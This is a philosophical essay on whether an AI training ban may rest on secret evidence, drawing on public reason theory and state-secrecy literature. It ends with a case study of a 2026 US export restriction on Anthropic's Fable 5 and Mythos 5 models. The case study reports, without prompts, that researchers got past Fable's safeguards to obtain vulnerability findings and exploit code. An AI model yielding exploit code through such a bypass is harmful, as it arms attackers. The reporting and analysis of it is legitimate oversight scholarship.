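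Suppose a leading AI company lobbies for the ban, citing a finding from its own laboratory. It has already finished the kind of large run that its rivals are planning. The company holds no public office, so Rawls's duty doesn't seem to reach it. But the usual excuse for private citizens doesn't fit it well. Wong sets ordinary citizens aside because they have negligible influence on political outcomes compared with officials, which is hardly true of a large company. Rawls himself complains that corporate interests distort or even preclude public discussion through their political contributions.

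Lazar's discussion of medicine gives rivals another reason not to take the company's word. He accepts that patients may sensibly prefer a treatment that works to one that doctors can explain, but trials can verify that the treatment works, and patients have good reason to trust their doctors, whose interests match their own. The rivals can't verify the company's finding, and the company gains if they believe it. Legislators should therefore discount the company's testimony, and the company has a weak case for withholding anything that is merely commercially sensitive, although none of this makes it a trustee of public power.

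The legislator has the full duty because her vote turns a demand into a law. She can't meet it by pointing to the campaign group or the company, since their unexplained confidence is no more useful to citizens than hers. If she can't get enough of the finding released, she can vote for whatever weaker rule the public evidence supports, or vote for the ban anyway and accept that she has overridden a duty. Lazar allows that a good enough end can sometimes justify objectionable means, if no less objectionable means would achieve something comparably valuable, but he thinks a "moral residue" remains. That seems a fair description of a conscientious vote for a ban based on a secret finding, though an unscrupulous legislator could describe her vote the same way.

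How much the regulator has to explain depends on how much the statute leaves it to decide. If the law sets a numerical limit, the regulator can explain a fine by citing the limit and the size of the run. It doesn't have to defend the limit itself, because the legislature chose it. But if the law forbids "dangerous" runs and leaves the regulator to decide which runs those are, the regulator makes the coercive choice and has to justify it. Lazar's requirement that people know the rules in advance also counts against the vaguer law. If a company appealed its fine, the judges might have to uphold it on a ground they couldn't publish, even though their duty to give public reasons is the strictest of all.

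### Arguing in public from a private conviction

Suppose a campaigner was convinced by the secret finding, which she read under a confidentiality agreement. In public she might avoid mentioning it and make a sound argument based only on published accidents and the difficulty of testing large models, even though that argument isn't what convinced her.

This needn't be insincere. Neither Rawls's sincerity condition nor Quong's stricter principle depends on which reason came first in her thinking. She meets both if she believes the published evidence justifies the ban by itself.

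She breaks Quong's rule if she thinks the published argument is weak and uses it as cover. Tyndal's rule is looser, but he would also object. He says that pressing someone to accept a conclusion through inferences you know to be invalid treats them as someone to be persuaded by any means necessary.

The philosopher Brian Carey proposes an honesty principle, which Wong quotes. Anyone who offers a reason in politics should publicly declare whether she believes it is a public reason sufficient to justify the proposal. The campaigner could then say that the published evidence supports only a duty to report large runs, and that she wants a ban for a reason she can't reveal. That honesty may be all anyone can ask of a private campaigner. Wong denies that it is enough for an official, because being honest about disrespecting citizens doesn't remove the disrespect, and admitting that a reason is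 inaccessible doesn't give them access to it.

Carey's account of manipulation also distinguishes between two kinds of withholding. He says that people manipulate others when they withhold information because they believe it would lead them to the "wrong" conclusion. The campaigner's finding would lead listeners towards her own conclusion, so she has no such motive for hiding it. A lobbyist who hid results that made large runs look safer would have exactly that motive. (Wong is less forgiving. He thinks that someone who hides the reason she really finds sufficient also seems to be manipulating her audience.)

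Something is still wrong with her silence, even if she believes her public argument. Rawls describes deliberating citizens as people who suppose that discussion may change their minds. If an opponent shows that the accident statistics are mistaken, she will still want the ban, and he will have spent his effort rebutting an argument she didn't need. She could prevent this by saying that she has another reason she can't discuss, unless even that hint would be dangerous. Rawls similarly requires people who argue from premises that only their audience holds to say plainly that they don't assert those premises themselves.

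### Does the demand favour inaction?

Defenders of the ban complain more broadly that public reason seems to require evidence from them and nothing from people who want no law. If the defenders can't publish their evidence, they lose, and the training runs go ahead.

Publishing evidence that a technology is dangerous is more likely to cause harm than publishing evidence that it is useful. A debate confined to published evidence could therefore be biased towards permitting the technology, even if everyone in it reasoned perfectly.

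Theorists who follow Gaus intend the asymmetry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on public reason explains that people are free in that nobody is naturally subject to anyone else's authority. Tyndal, citing Gaus and Quong, bases each citizen's power to defeat a law on this freedom. When a law fails, people remain free to do what it would have forbidden.

The requirement of public justification doesn't produce this result by itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the requirement specifies when coercion is justified but not what to do about coercion that isn't. Theorists add a liberty principle to settle that. The entry attributes versions of it to Joel Feinberg, Rawls and Stanley Benn, who put the burden of justification on whoever interferes. Someone could instead combine public justification with a rule that the total amount of unjustified coercion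 should be as small as possible, and the state might have to act to prevent coercion by others.

Even with a liberty principle, the default isn't necessarily to have no law. One reply to the worry that almost every law would fail is that citizens have an interest in having some rules, so they have reason to accept imperfect ones. The company might have good reason to prefer a duty to report large training runs over no law. In that case, leaving the secret out of the debate leads to a milder law rather than none.

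Wong argues that the status quo deserves no special privilege. Vallier had argued that blocking a law on private grounds is less objectionable than imposing one, because blocking coerces nobody. Wong's counterexample is a state that prohibits same-sex marriage. A Catholic legislator who votes down a reform there for religious reasons helps to sustain an arrangement that gay citizens could reasonably reject. The existing law already distributes rights and duties and backs them with force, so a vote to keep it also needs a justification.

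The same is true of a world without the training ban. If someone blocked the entrance to a data centre because she feared the training run inside, the police would remove her, so the state already uses force on the company's side. A legislator who voted against the ban because of a classified report about a foreign rival would owe citizens an explanation, just as the ban's supporters do.

But on Wong's argument, blocking a reform wrongs people only if they could reasonably reject the existing arrangement, and the sponsors can't easily show this. In the marriage example, anyone can see what the law denies to gay couples. To show that citizens could reasonably reject a world with large training runs, the sponsors would have to show that the runs are dangerous, and their best evidence for that is the finding.

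Giving up the presumption in favour of liberty doesn't make secret evidence public, but it can change which bans depend on that evidence. Suppose the chance of a serious danger is 30% on the published evidence and 70% once a secret finding is included. If the chance must reach 50% for a ban to overcome the presumption, the ban depends on the secret finding. If the state should simply choose whichever option looks better, and the ban looks better at anything above 25%, the published evidence is enough and the finding only adds confidence.

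### What developers owe

Defenders of the ban can also demand reasons from the developers. A company that endangers other people with a large training run may hold the best evidence about the danger and refuse to publish it. It seems unfair for such a company to insist on seeing the state's reasons while withholding its own.

Lazar gives this argument some support. He thinks political philosophers focus too much on the state, and that anyone's power over others is presumptively objectionable. By power he means the ability to shape other people's prospects, options or attitudes when they can't do the same in return. His idea of liberty includes protection from the *risk* of wrongful interference, so a presumption in favour of liberty needn't favour the developer. He also complains about secrecy, citing OpenAI's refusal to disclose GPT-4's training data or number of parameters (the internal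 values that encode what a model has learned).

If the withheld finding is correct, a company that starts a very large run has power in this sense, because its managers can change the prospects of people who have no comparable power over them. The company can't defend itself by saying that its customers accepted its terms of service. Lazar notes that consent to digital services often affects third parties who never consented. This applies even more to a catastrophe.

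The obvious reply is that private risk-taking isn't state coercion. The company threatens nobody and doesn't punish people for disobeying it. Drivers impose small risks on pedestrians every day without giving them public reasons. Some theorists extend public justification beyond coercion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Gaus and Chad Van Schoelandt apply it to moral demands people make on one another, and Colin Bird applies it to legislation that affects citizens' standing even if it forces nobody to do anything. These extensions don't seem to cover the company either, because a training run is neither a moral demand nor legislation.

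Lazar's strictest requirements don't apply to the company either, because he reserves them for power used to govern, which means settling, implementing and enforcing the norms of an institution. A social media company governs when it decides which posts to remove. A company training a model may be acting recklessly, but it isn't making rules for anyone.

This reply is right about the concepts, but it doesn't show that developers owe the public no reasons. Drivers are allowed to take risks partly because a public body has set speed limits and licensing rules and given reasons for them. A training run need not be coercive for the people it endangers to deserve an explanation. Lazar says that standards can be permissive when the stakes are low, but here the parties disagree about how high the stakes are. The developer therefore owes outsiders at least the evidence they need to judge the risk,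 unless publishing it would be dangerous. A legislature can require that disclosure and justify it publicly without any secret finding, because it is enough that the company is taking risks with other people's lives and knows more about those risks than they do.

However, a developer's secrecy doesn't excuse the state's. If a company hides its safety results and the government then bans its project because of a finding that the government hides, citizens are missing both sets of evidence. The developer's conduct mainly affects its own standing to complain. If it has run the same experiment and got the same result, it can hardly protest that nobody has shown it the reason for the ban, because it already has it. A smaller rival that hasn't run the experiment could still make that protest, and so could any citizen.

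## Can it be legitimate to keep the reasons secret?

A legislator who votes for the two-year training ban owes citizens an explanation, but she can't give them the one that convinced her. She might say that the ban is legitimate anyway, because the finding is true whether or not anyone else sees it. She might also say that a coming disaster left her no choice, or that the legislature openly debated whether to act on secret findings and decided that it should. Philosophers have discussed versions of all these answers, but mostly about wars and intelligence services, so applying them to the ban goes beyond what they wrote.

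### A fact that citizens cannot know

Brinkmann offers the most support for the first answer. He uses Anthony, the conscript who must fight a just war for reasons known only to politicians and diplomats, to show why people want legitimacy to be transparent. Legitimacy is transparent if anyone with average mental capacities could feasibly find out whether a government or policy has it. Brinkmann then gives two arguments that legitimacy isn't always transparent.

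The direct argument, from hidden injustice, is that extreme injustice makes a use of power illegitimate and people can't always detect such injustice. Brinkmann points out that some members of past societies that practised slavery and colonial exploitation had ordinary minds but were in no position to see the injustice. Even a very simple theory of justice has this problem. Suppose property is justly held whenever someone first acquired it from nature and every later exchange was voluntary. To apply that theory to a field, you would have to know the field's whole history.

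One reply is that even extreme injustice may be permissible if it is the only way to avoid a greater evil. Brinkmann accepts this for the sake of argument and limits his first premise to unnecessary injustice. This makes his conclusion easier to reach, because people then have to find out both whether a policy is extremely unjust and whether the injustice is necessary. He also comes closest here to helping the ban's sponsors. If necessity can excuse an injustice, and outsiders can't always see the necessity, then a policy that looks indefensible might be permissible for a reason nobody outside the government knows.

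The indirect argument starts from one use of the idea of legitimacy, which is to criticise those in power. But what people can know depends partly on their place in society, which those in power help to determine. If legitimacy had to be transparent, a regime could escape the charge of illegitimacy by keeping people sufficiently confused. Brinkmann imagines a deeply unjust capitalist society (he says a socialist one would do as well) whose members mostly accept rationalisations of the system and can't imagine a fundamental criticism of it. He thinks such a criticism would still be correct.

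This second argument is awkward for the sponsors to borrow because it is a reason to worry about governments that control what their citizens can know. A government that keeps its reasons for a law secret has that kind of control.

Neither argument shows that a hidden justification is enough for legitimacy, which the sponsors need to show. Suppose a law is legitimate only if it isn't extremely unjust *and* officials have published adequate reasons for it. Legitimacy would then be intransparent, because people might fail to notice the injustice, but the training ban would still be illegitimate because its reasons are secret. Brinkmann never claims that officials may withhold reasons whenever they like.

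If legitimacy depends only on the facts, the sponsors can be wrong about it too. A sponsor who misses a programming error imposes an illegitimate ban, however careful and sincere she is. Sponsors could also have a separate duty to explain even a legitimate ban. An employer may be entitled to close a dangerous workshop but still wrong the staff by refusing to say why.

### Peter's accessibility objection

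The philosopher Fabienne Peter objects to any theory on which a decision could be legitimate even though nobody was in a position to judge that it was. As Brinkmann reports her view, some normative concepts orient us towards what is really the case, while others settle what we should believe or do. Peter holds that legitimacy is mainly of the second kind, and that a fact can't settle what we should do if we have no access to it.

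Brinkmann replies by asking what "settle" means. If it means that the answer won't change, legitimacy doesn't settle anything, because governments can gain and lose it. If it means that further discussion is pointless, legitimacy doesn't settle anything either. If it means that we *know* what to do, the objection assumes what it is supposed to prove. If it means that our reasons favour one course of action, the objection relies on the disputed general view that people have reasons to do only what they can find out they should do.

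Legitimacy can also be read as a way to help people coordinate. Governments achieve more when citizens support them on moral grounds, and citizens can't give that kind of support unless they can see for themselves that an institution deserves it. Brinkmann answers that habit, self-interest and fear of punishment can also keep a government working. He adds that stability is sometimes worth sacrificing. In his example, a feminist government that sets out to abolish patriarchy could have a right to the obedience of sexists who can't see that it has any right to exist.

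That seems plausible, but the sexists have heard the government's case and can't see its force, whereas the company whose project the training ban stops hasn't heard it.

A note in Brinkmann's article shows that Peter's claim is weaker than the objection Brinkmann answers. She requires only that at least one citizen have access to the grounds of legitimacy. Anthony's war passes this test because the diplomats know why it is just. The training ban passes too, because its sponsors are citizens. A requirement that a law's sponsors can meet by themselves gives everyone else very little protection.

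One could ask for something in between, such as letting as many people as possible know whether a law is legitimate. Brinkmann objects that this would lead us to prefer crude theories of legitimacy to better ones, because crude theories are easier to apply. He is right that this is a bad way to choose a theory, but his objection doesn't give a state a reason to hide evidence that it could safely show to more people.

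### Necessity and the sliding threshold

The second answer was that the sponsors had no choice. Governments defend their secrets in the same way, but Mokrosinska (2022), in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, concludes that necessity cannot give a state the authority to keep secrets.

She finds two forms of the defence. The first is that secrecy protects the state's survival. Gabriel Schoenfeld defends the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, by arguing that self-preservation is the most basic business of a democracy. The second is that secrecy allows the government to get things done. British ministers refused to release the minutes of the March 2003 Cabinet meetings on military action in Iraq, arguing that ministers need privacy to challenge one another. The sponsors of the training ban would presumably use the first form.

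Both forms weigh a benefit against principles of democratic government, such as the right of citizens to hold officials to account and to share in making the laws. Mokrosinska treats these as principles that bind officials even when breaking them would do some good. Someone who agrees, but thinks officials may break them to prevent a catastrophe, will probably adopt threshold deontology, the view that moral constraints apply until the consequences of respecting them become bad enough. Beyond that threshold, the right action depends on the consequences.

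Mokrosinska rejects threshold deontology, drawing on what the legal scholars Alon Harel and Assaf Sharon wrote about torture. They ask why large consequences should determine right and wrong if small ones don't. They also think a rule permitting torture in emergencies would corrupt the officials who apply it. Even an official who decides against torture has treated it as an option, when she shouldn't have considered it at all.

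Her main complaint is that thresholds fall over time. People disagree about where the threshold lies, so the state ends up deciding. When an unforeseen threat appears, officials conclude that they can deal with it only by lowering the threshold. They can make the same argument about the next threat, and eventually the principle no longer restrains them.

The law has a similar problem. The constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet asks us to list every emergency that would justify suspending the law, and then to imagine one that isn't on the list. The government can say that this emergency is urgent enough to justify suspending the list too. Tushnet thinks that anyone who accepts suspending the law has no answer to this.

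Mokrosinska gives examples of the slide. British ministers can veto the release of official documents in "exceptional circumstances". The Information Commissioner complained that if ministers kept vetoing most orders to release Cabinet minutes, such minutes would count as exceptional by definition. After the 2015 attack on the Bataclan theatre in Paris, the French government used its emergency powers to ban protests at a climate summit two weeks later and put climate activists under house arrest.

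From this she concludes that no principle can determine in advance when necessity suspends the other principles. But political authority, unlike mere power, rests on principles and is limited by them. So necessity can't be a source of authority.

The same slide could happen with AI. Suppose the legislature resolves to act on secret findings only when a million lives are at stake. A year later, the sponsors return with a secret finding that a hundred thousand lives are at risk, but sooner, and ask for a lower threshold. With an ordinary threat, such as a flood, voters could see that officials were asking for more power to deal with less danger, but they couldn't check either number if the findings were secret.

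### What a defender of thresholds can reply

Mokrosinska considers the reply that if officials may sometimes break the rules, they need a way to recognise when they may, and whatever they use is itself a rule. Someone could write that rule down, so it seems necessity can be codified after all. She answers, again following Harel and Sharon, that circumstances covered by a rule would no longer be exceptional. She adds that if we need a second rule to know when the first applies, we will need a third to know when the second does.

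This answer isn't convincing. A fire service can have rules about when its crews may break down a door, even though a fire is exceptional for each householder. The regress also proves too much, since it would apply to any rule with conditions attached, including the rule that people may use force in self-defence.

A defender of thresholds could also object to the comparison with torture. The moral prohibition on torture is nearly absolute, but freedom of information laws routinely contain exemptions, and few people think the police wrong the public by concealing an informant's name. If accountability never required officials to reveal everything, then keeping some secrets doesn't violate it, and nobody has to explain how a violation could be permissible.

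The remaining argument, about the slide, seems better as a warning about officials than as a proof that thresholds are incoherent. A legislature can set a threshold and refuse to move it. But the warning is particularly serious for a policy like the training ban, because the people who would have to resist the slide can't see how large each new danger is. The sponsors can reasonably reject Mokrosinska's claim that no rule about necessity is possible, but they would still have to say who, other than themselves, will enforce the rule.

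### Vindicating a ban when nothing happens

Mokrosinska doesn't conclude that a state must let itself perish. She borrows the philosopher David Owen's distinction between justification and vindication. Justifying an action means giving reasons for it that are available independently and in advance. An action is vindicated if nobody could justify it beforehand but those who did it turn out, all things considered, to have no reason to regret it. Vindication describes how people feel about politicians with dirty hands, who did something wrong that everyone is glad they did, but it doesn't make the action right in retrospect.

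On this view, if only necessity supports the training ban, the ban could never be an exercise of democratic authority, though the public might one day have no reason to regret it. The sponsors can't appeal to that when they vote, because it hasn't happened yet. It also wouldn't help a company that has paid a fine, because the state would still have lacked the authority to collect it.

Vindication is easiest to understand when people can see what the wrongdoing achieved. In *Why states have no right to privacy* (2018), Mokrosinska mentions someone who breaks into your car to get an accident victim to hospital. You can see who was helped in that case, but if the training ban works, the public will see only two years without any victims.

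Two years without an incident are no evidence that the ban was needed. Suppose a citizen thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, and suppose the ban would certainly prevent it. She should then expect two years without an incident whether or not the danger is real, so afterwards she should still think the chance is 20%.

If the ban can fail, quiet years are slight evidence against the sponsors. Suppose that a real danger would get past the ban one time in ten, perhaps because somebody breaks the law. In 1,000 such cases, 200 of the dangers are real, and 180 of those stay quiet, as do all 800 false alarms. So after two quiet years, the chance that the danger was real is 180 in 980, or about 18%, down from 20%. A disaster would be the most persuasive evidence that the sponsors were right, but it would also show that their ban had failed.

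Some other evidence would therefore have to show that the ban was justified. The sponsors might publish the finding once defences exist, so that other researchers could check it, or the danger might appear in a country that had no ban. Publication would be much better, but it depends on the people who hold the secret.

In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), the political theorist Rahul Sagar discusses why disclosing secrets later may fail to hold officials to account. Jeremy Bentham had hoped that every state secret could eventually be published without harm, and that the public could then judge the officials responsible. But he admitted that in defence and foreign relations one could hardly set a limit on how long that would take. The executive usually decides when disclosure has become safe, and officials may also destroy documents, as they did during the Iran-Contra affair.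 Replacing the officials may not help, because their successors can release or withhold papers to suit themselves. Sagar's example is an order by President George W. Bush that let a sitting president withhold the papers of past ones. Bush issued it shortly before the release of Ronald Reagan's papers, which historians expected to contain information about Iran-Contra and about people who were by then in Bush's administration.

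If the finding never becomes safe to publish, whether the ban can be vindicated depends on what vindication requires. If the public need only *have* no reason for regret, a ban could be vindicated without anyone outside the sponsors' circle being able to tell, and vindication would be as opaque as Brinkmann says legitimacy is. If the public must acknowledge that it has no regrets, a ban whose grounds stay secret forever will never be vindicated.

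Mokrosinska leans towards the second reading. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), on the Blog of the APA, she writes that extraordinary measures still need acknowledgement from within the political order, but she leaves open what form it should take. Courts might exempt the officials from punishment, or the public might judge them afterwards. Neither option suits the training ban well. Legislators who pass a statute have usually broken no law, so a court has nothing to excuse, and a public that can't see the finding can't judge much beyond the sponsors' sincerity. Compensating the companies might be the most practical way for a state to admit that it acted without authority, and the state could pay them before the finding is safe to publish.

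### Debating the secrecy in public

The legislature could ask for the public's agreement beforehand instead of waiting for a verdict afterwards. The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson hold that secrecy can be legitimate if it is necessary and if the public has debated whether it is necessary and in what form. Thompson calls this "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy". Officials needn't reveal the secret, but they have to admit that they are keeping one, explain why in terms of general policy, and let people know how they make such decisions. Gutmann and Thompson also want citizens to be able to review the details after the government has carried out the policy.

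This rules out what theorists call deep secrets, which the public doesn't know exist. The Manhattan Project was a deep secret, and even many of the people working on it didn't know what they were building. A secret is shallow when people know that the government is withholding something but not what it is. For example, the public knows that intelligence agencies gather information on terrorist suspects, but not how each programme works.

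The finding behind the training ban is a shallow secret, because the sponsors admit they have it. To satisfy Gutmann and Thompson, the legislature might first pass a general law on when it will restrict AI for undisclosed reasons. The law could set out who must examine a finding, how long a restriction may last and when the finding must be published. Everybody could debate these rules. The company could argue that two years is too long, or that a finding should never count if it comes from a competitor.

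However, Gutmann and Thompson's condition fits the ban less well than it first appears to, because they were thinking of policies whose *details* are secret. In Sagar's example, a government would need public approval to have secret prisons at all, but wouldn't have to discuss any particular prison. Citizens can decide whether secret prisons are acceptable without knowing where they are. With the training ban, everyone knows the details, including the size limit and the fines, but the case for having a ban is secret. So citizens can decide in advance whether the state should ever act on hidden findings, but they can't decide whether this ban is justified.

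Thompson himself doubts that such limited information is enough for citizens to authorise a policy. He concedes that people judging a general policy often miss what is controversial about a particular application. A citizen might support secrecy because she assumes the secret finding is something like instructions for making a weapon. She might feel differently if she knew it was a forecast with wide margins of error, but the secrecy prevents her from finding out.

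Sagar objects that giving reasons for a secret can itself be harmful. The executive will again be the one to judge how harmful, and it can then decline to give reasons or give very vague ones. American governments refused for decades to publish even a total for intelligence spending. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, told Congress that publishing a single figure would immediately start a debate about what it included and why it had changed, and that the debate would soon bring out the details.

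The training ban is vulnerable to this objection if the finding is one of Bostrom's idea hazards, because even explaining the secrecy may then reveal the finding. The sponsors will probably say only that a description would help others reproduce the danger, as any sponsor of a secret restriction would.

But Sagar's objection is much weaker against a general law, especially if the legislature passes it before anyone has a finding to protect, because a debate about secrecy at that point reveals nothing. The difficulty returns when officials apply the law. Second-order publicity can therefore give citizens control over the rules for keeping secrets, but not much control over whether officials have followed them.

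Mokrosinska objects instead that even if citizens had enough information, their deliberation couldn't authorise an appeal to necessity, because necessity can't be turned into the kind of rule that authority requires. This seems to overlook that Gutmann and Thompson require public deliberation as well as necessity. If citizens openly adopt a rule about secrets, the authority to keep them could come from that decision, and necessity would only be the citizens' reason for making it.

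### Authority without regard to content

Mokrosinska's own defence of state secrecy starts from who made a decision. She shares a traditional view that political authority is content-independent, meaning that its directives bind people because of their source, whatever they require. Drivers in France should keep to the right because that is the law there, and they would have the same reason to keep to the left if the law required that. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart coined the term "content-independent", and Joseph Raz says that a directive binds because someone in authority has said so. Many theorists of democracy agree, because people who disagree about what is just still need a way of making decisions that binds them all.

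Mokrosinska extends this to secrets. If the authority of a policy doesn't depend on its content, then it doesn't depend on what citizens think of the content, or on whether they know it. So a policy can have authority even when the state has hidden its content from them. Citizens authorise the power to make decisions within certain limits. They have to know the limits and the procedure, but not each decision.

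On her view, people's lack of knowledge doesn't undermine a secret policy's authority, so the policy doesn't need second-order publicity to have authority. She thinks such publicity helps somewhat with the separate problem of holding officials to account.

In her view, a secret policy loses this authority if it violates the values for which people accept authority, such as equality, justice and privacy, or if officials ignore the proper procedures. Somebody has to be able to check whether this has happened, so she defends only shallow secrets. Poland's part in the CIA's secret detention programme fails both conditions, because it was a deep secret and covered up human rights abuses.

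A companion article, *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), answers a further objection, that nobody can follow a secret directive. Raz holds that an authority must be able to communicate with the people it directs. The article argues that this requires the authority to be open only with the people whose actions the directive is meant to guide. An intelligence programme guides intelligence officers, so they, rather than the public, need to know about it.

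The training ban meets these conditions more easily than most of the secrets Mokrosinska has in mind. The companies it directs know exactly what they may not do. The finding doesn't direct anybody, and the sponsors admit that it exists. Mokrosinska says that an authoritative directive binds people regardless of the considerations behind it. So her view seems to imply that the ban has authority if the legislature followed its normal procedures and the ban violates none of the basic values.

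That may not answer the objection from public reason, because even if citizens don't need to know something, it is a large step to say that the state may hide it. Tennis players have to accept an umpire's mistaken call, but that doesn't explain how anyone gets to be an umpire or settle whether the players may ask to see a replay. Similarly, content-independence explains why citizens should obey a valid law they dislike, and Rawls agrees that they should. But the objection to the ban is that the state may not make coercive laws in the first place for reasons it won't disclose.

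Someone who believes in public reason could accept Mokrosinska's whole argument and add public justification to her list of limits on authority. The ban would then fall outside the legislature's authority, just as a law that denied a minority equal votes would. Mokrosinska doesn't list public justification, so the disagreement is about which limits authority has. Content-independence can't settle that, because it only describes how authority works within those limits.

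Someone also has to enforce Mokrosinska's limits. If a leading AI company lobbied for the training ban, citizens might wonder whether the ban violates equality by protecting that company from its rivals, but they can't check without seeing the finding. Mokrosinska suggests oversight committees that include the opposition, as in Germany, where the majority and minority parties take turns in the chair. She also suggests a second body to which the committee can refer what it learns. Sagar thinks such committees shift the danger of abuse rather than eliminate it. Members of the governing party may protect the government, and its opponents may leak to embarrass it. Members may also know little. Most of the US Senate's intelligence committee learned about a warrantless wiretapping programme from the news.

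Mokrosinska says that necessity can't authorise secrets, but also that the state may have authority to keep them. *The People's Right to Know* suggests how these positions fit together. It argues that the right to know was limited from the start, because the citizens who hold it also authorise the state to classify some information. A government that keeps a secret within those limits doesn't violate the right, so it has to plead necessity only if it goes beyond them, and then it can hope for vindication at most. This gives the sponsors a good reason to get a general law on secret findings passed early, since without one they are more likely to have to plead an emergency.

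### Keeping the secrecy secret

Both second-order publicity and Mokrosinska's account of authority require officials to admit that they have a secret. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that morality might not require even that. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he argues that if the right action is the one with the best consequences, it may sometimes be right to do secretly what would be wrong to do openly, because openness would encourage others to do the same in worse circumstances. It may also be right to teach one morality to an enlightened few and another to everyone else. He concludes that this doctrine should itself be kept largely secret, since most people would react badly to it. Philosophers call this view esoteric morality.

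A sponsor who followed Sidgwick wouldn't tell the public that she was withholding a finding. She might instead justify the restriction by saying that large training runs use too much electricity. Citizens would then spend two years debating the power grid. The company might build its own generators, and the legislature would then raise a different objection.

This is worse than the original ban. The public can't ask for a committee to examine a finding it has never heard of, or demand that the finding be published later. It can't debate whether the state should act on secret findings, because it doesn't know that the state does. The sponsors also violate Rawls's sincerity condition, which the original sponsors satisfied, because they deceive people instead of just withholding information. The policy fails Kant's publicity principle too, since announcing the policy would defeat it.

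Yet a conscientious sponsor can move in this direction out of worry about hazardous information, because telling people that a dangerous finding exists may be enough to send some of them looking for it. Intelligence agencies have the same problem. Sagar describes "black" secrets, whose existence officials will neither confirm nor deny because doing either could reveal too much. Second-order publicity can therefore do harm, and for some findings the harm could be serious.

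The defences based on outcomes offer little protection against this reasoning. If legitimacy depended only on whether the danger is real, lying about the electricity supply wouldn't make the ban illegitimate, though it might be wrong for other reasons. The public might even be glad that the sponsors had lied once it learned the truth. The defences based on procedure do exclude this reasoning, because a legislature can't authorise a practice that its members have never heard of.

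A sponsor who thinks that even mentioning the finding is too dangerous can still propose the weaker rule that the public evidence supports, without being reckless or deceitful.

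## What happened when the US government restricted AI models on unpublished grounds?

In 2026 the US government restricted advanced AI models and told the public much less than the sponsors of the two-year training ban do. The sponsors keep the finding secret but publish the rule.

A government that restricts a model can hide four things: the evidence that the model is dangerous; the criteria for how bad the evidence must be or which models a rule covers; the procedure, including who decides, how long they may take and whether anyone can appeal; and the legal basis for its power to act. A good reason for hiding one of these may not justify hiding another.

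### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable before its release.

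Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The department cited national-security authorities and ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued over related records, alleges in its *Complaint* (2026) that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic says only that the order took effect immediately. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

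The public learned the letter's wording when Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. Commerce had imposed an "is informed" requirement under the export rules, which means it notified one particular company that it needed a licence. According to the essay, nobody has settled whether an AI provider "exports" anything when it answers a prompt from abroad. Rozenshtein, writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter, thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear.

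R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports Anthropic's claim that the letter offered no specific national security rationale. According to Anthropic's post of 30 June, which gives the fullest account of the evidence, researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. When the researchers prompted the model in a certain way, it identified a number of software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

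Anthropic disputes that this was serious. It says that many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks, and that every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also produce the exploit demonstration. By Anthropic's account, the technique allowed only routine defensive work, which Fable's safeguards had been blocking as a precaution.

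This is the right kind of comparison, since a bypass matters much less if it gives attackers only what they could already get elsewhere. But Anthropic had an interest in the result, and its post doesn't include the prompts, so readers can't rerun the tests. The comparison also doesn't address a worry the government might have had. Fable and Mythos share a model, and Anthropic says Mythos can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If only the safeguards separate the two, a minor bypass might be a sign of more serious ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no Mythos-level abilities and nobody had found a universal bypass, though it concedes that making any model fully resistant is probably impossible. It also says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards and agreed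 that they were extraordinarily strong.

Executives and experts also protested in a letter. According to *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, they argued that widely available models had similar capabilities, and that restricting Fable weakened American cyber defenders without meaningfully constraining adversaries. They named much the same models as Anthropic did, so unless they ran their own tests, the first claim adds little to Anthropic's. The second is a policy argument that anyone can assess without the Amazon report.

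The government approved renewed access to Mythos for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

Lifting the controls doesn't show who was right. Officials might have ended them because Anthropic had fixed a real danger, or because they had realised there wasn't much of one. CEPA notes that Anthropic was already in litigation with the administration over a separate matter, so it is also hard for outsiders to rule out that the controls were retaliation. If the government had published its reasons, outsiders would at least have had something to check.

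### What Executive Order 14409 says

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an order on testing advanced models before release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave agencies sixty days to set up two things.

The first is a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations and setting the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials. Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

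The second is a voluntary framework. Developers can ask the government whether a model is covered, and can give the government access for up to thirty days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government.

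The order's wording matters for the later dispute. It classifies the benchmarking process but doesn't apply the word "classified" to the framework, and it is less clear than most reports about whether the threshold is classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) describes the threshold as classified too, but the text could be read as classifying only the method that produces it. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order itself doesn't define a covered frontier model.

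### How voluntary is the framework?

The objection from public reason is about coercion, so it might seem not to apply to a scheme that companies can decline. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could have gaps if major developers refuse to take part.

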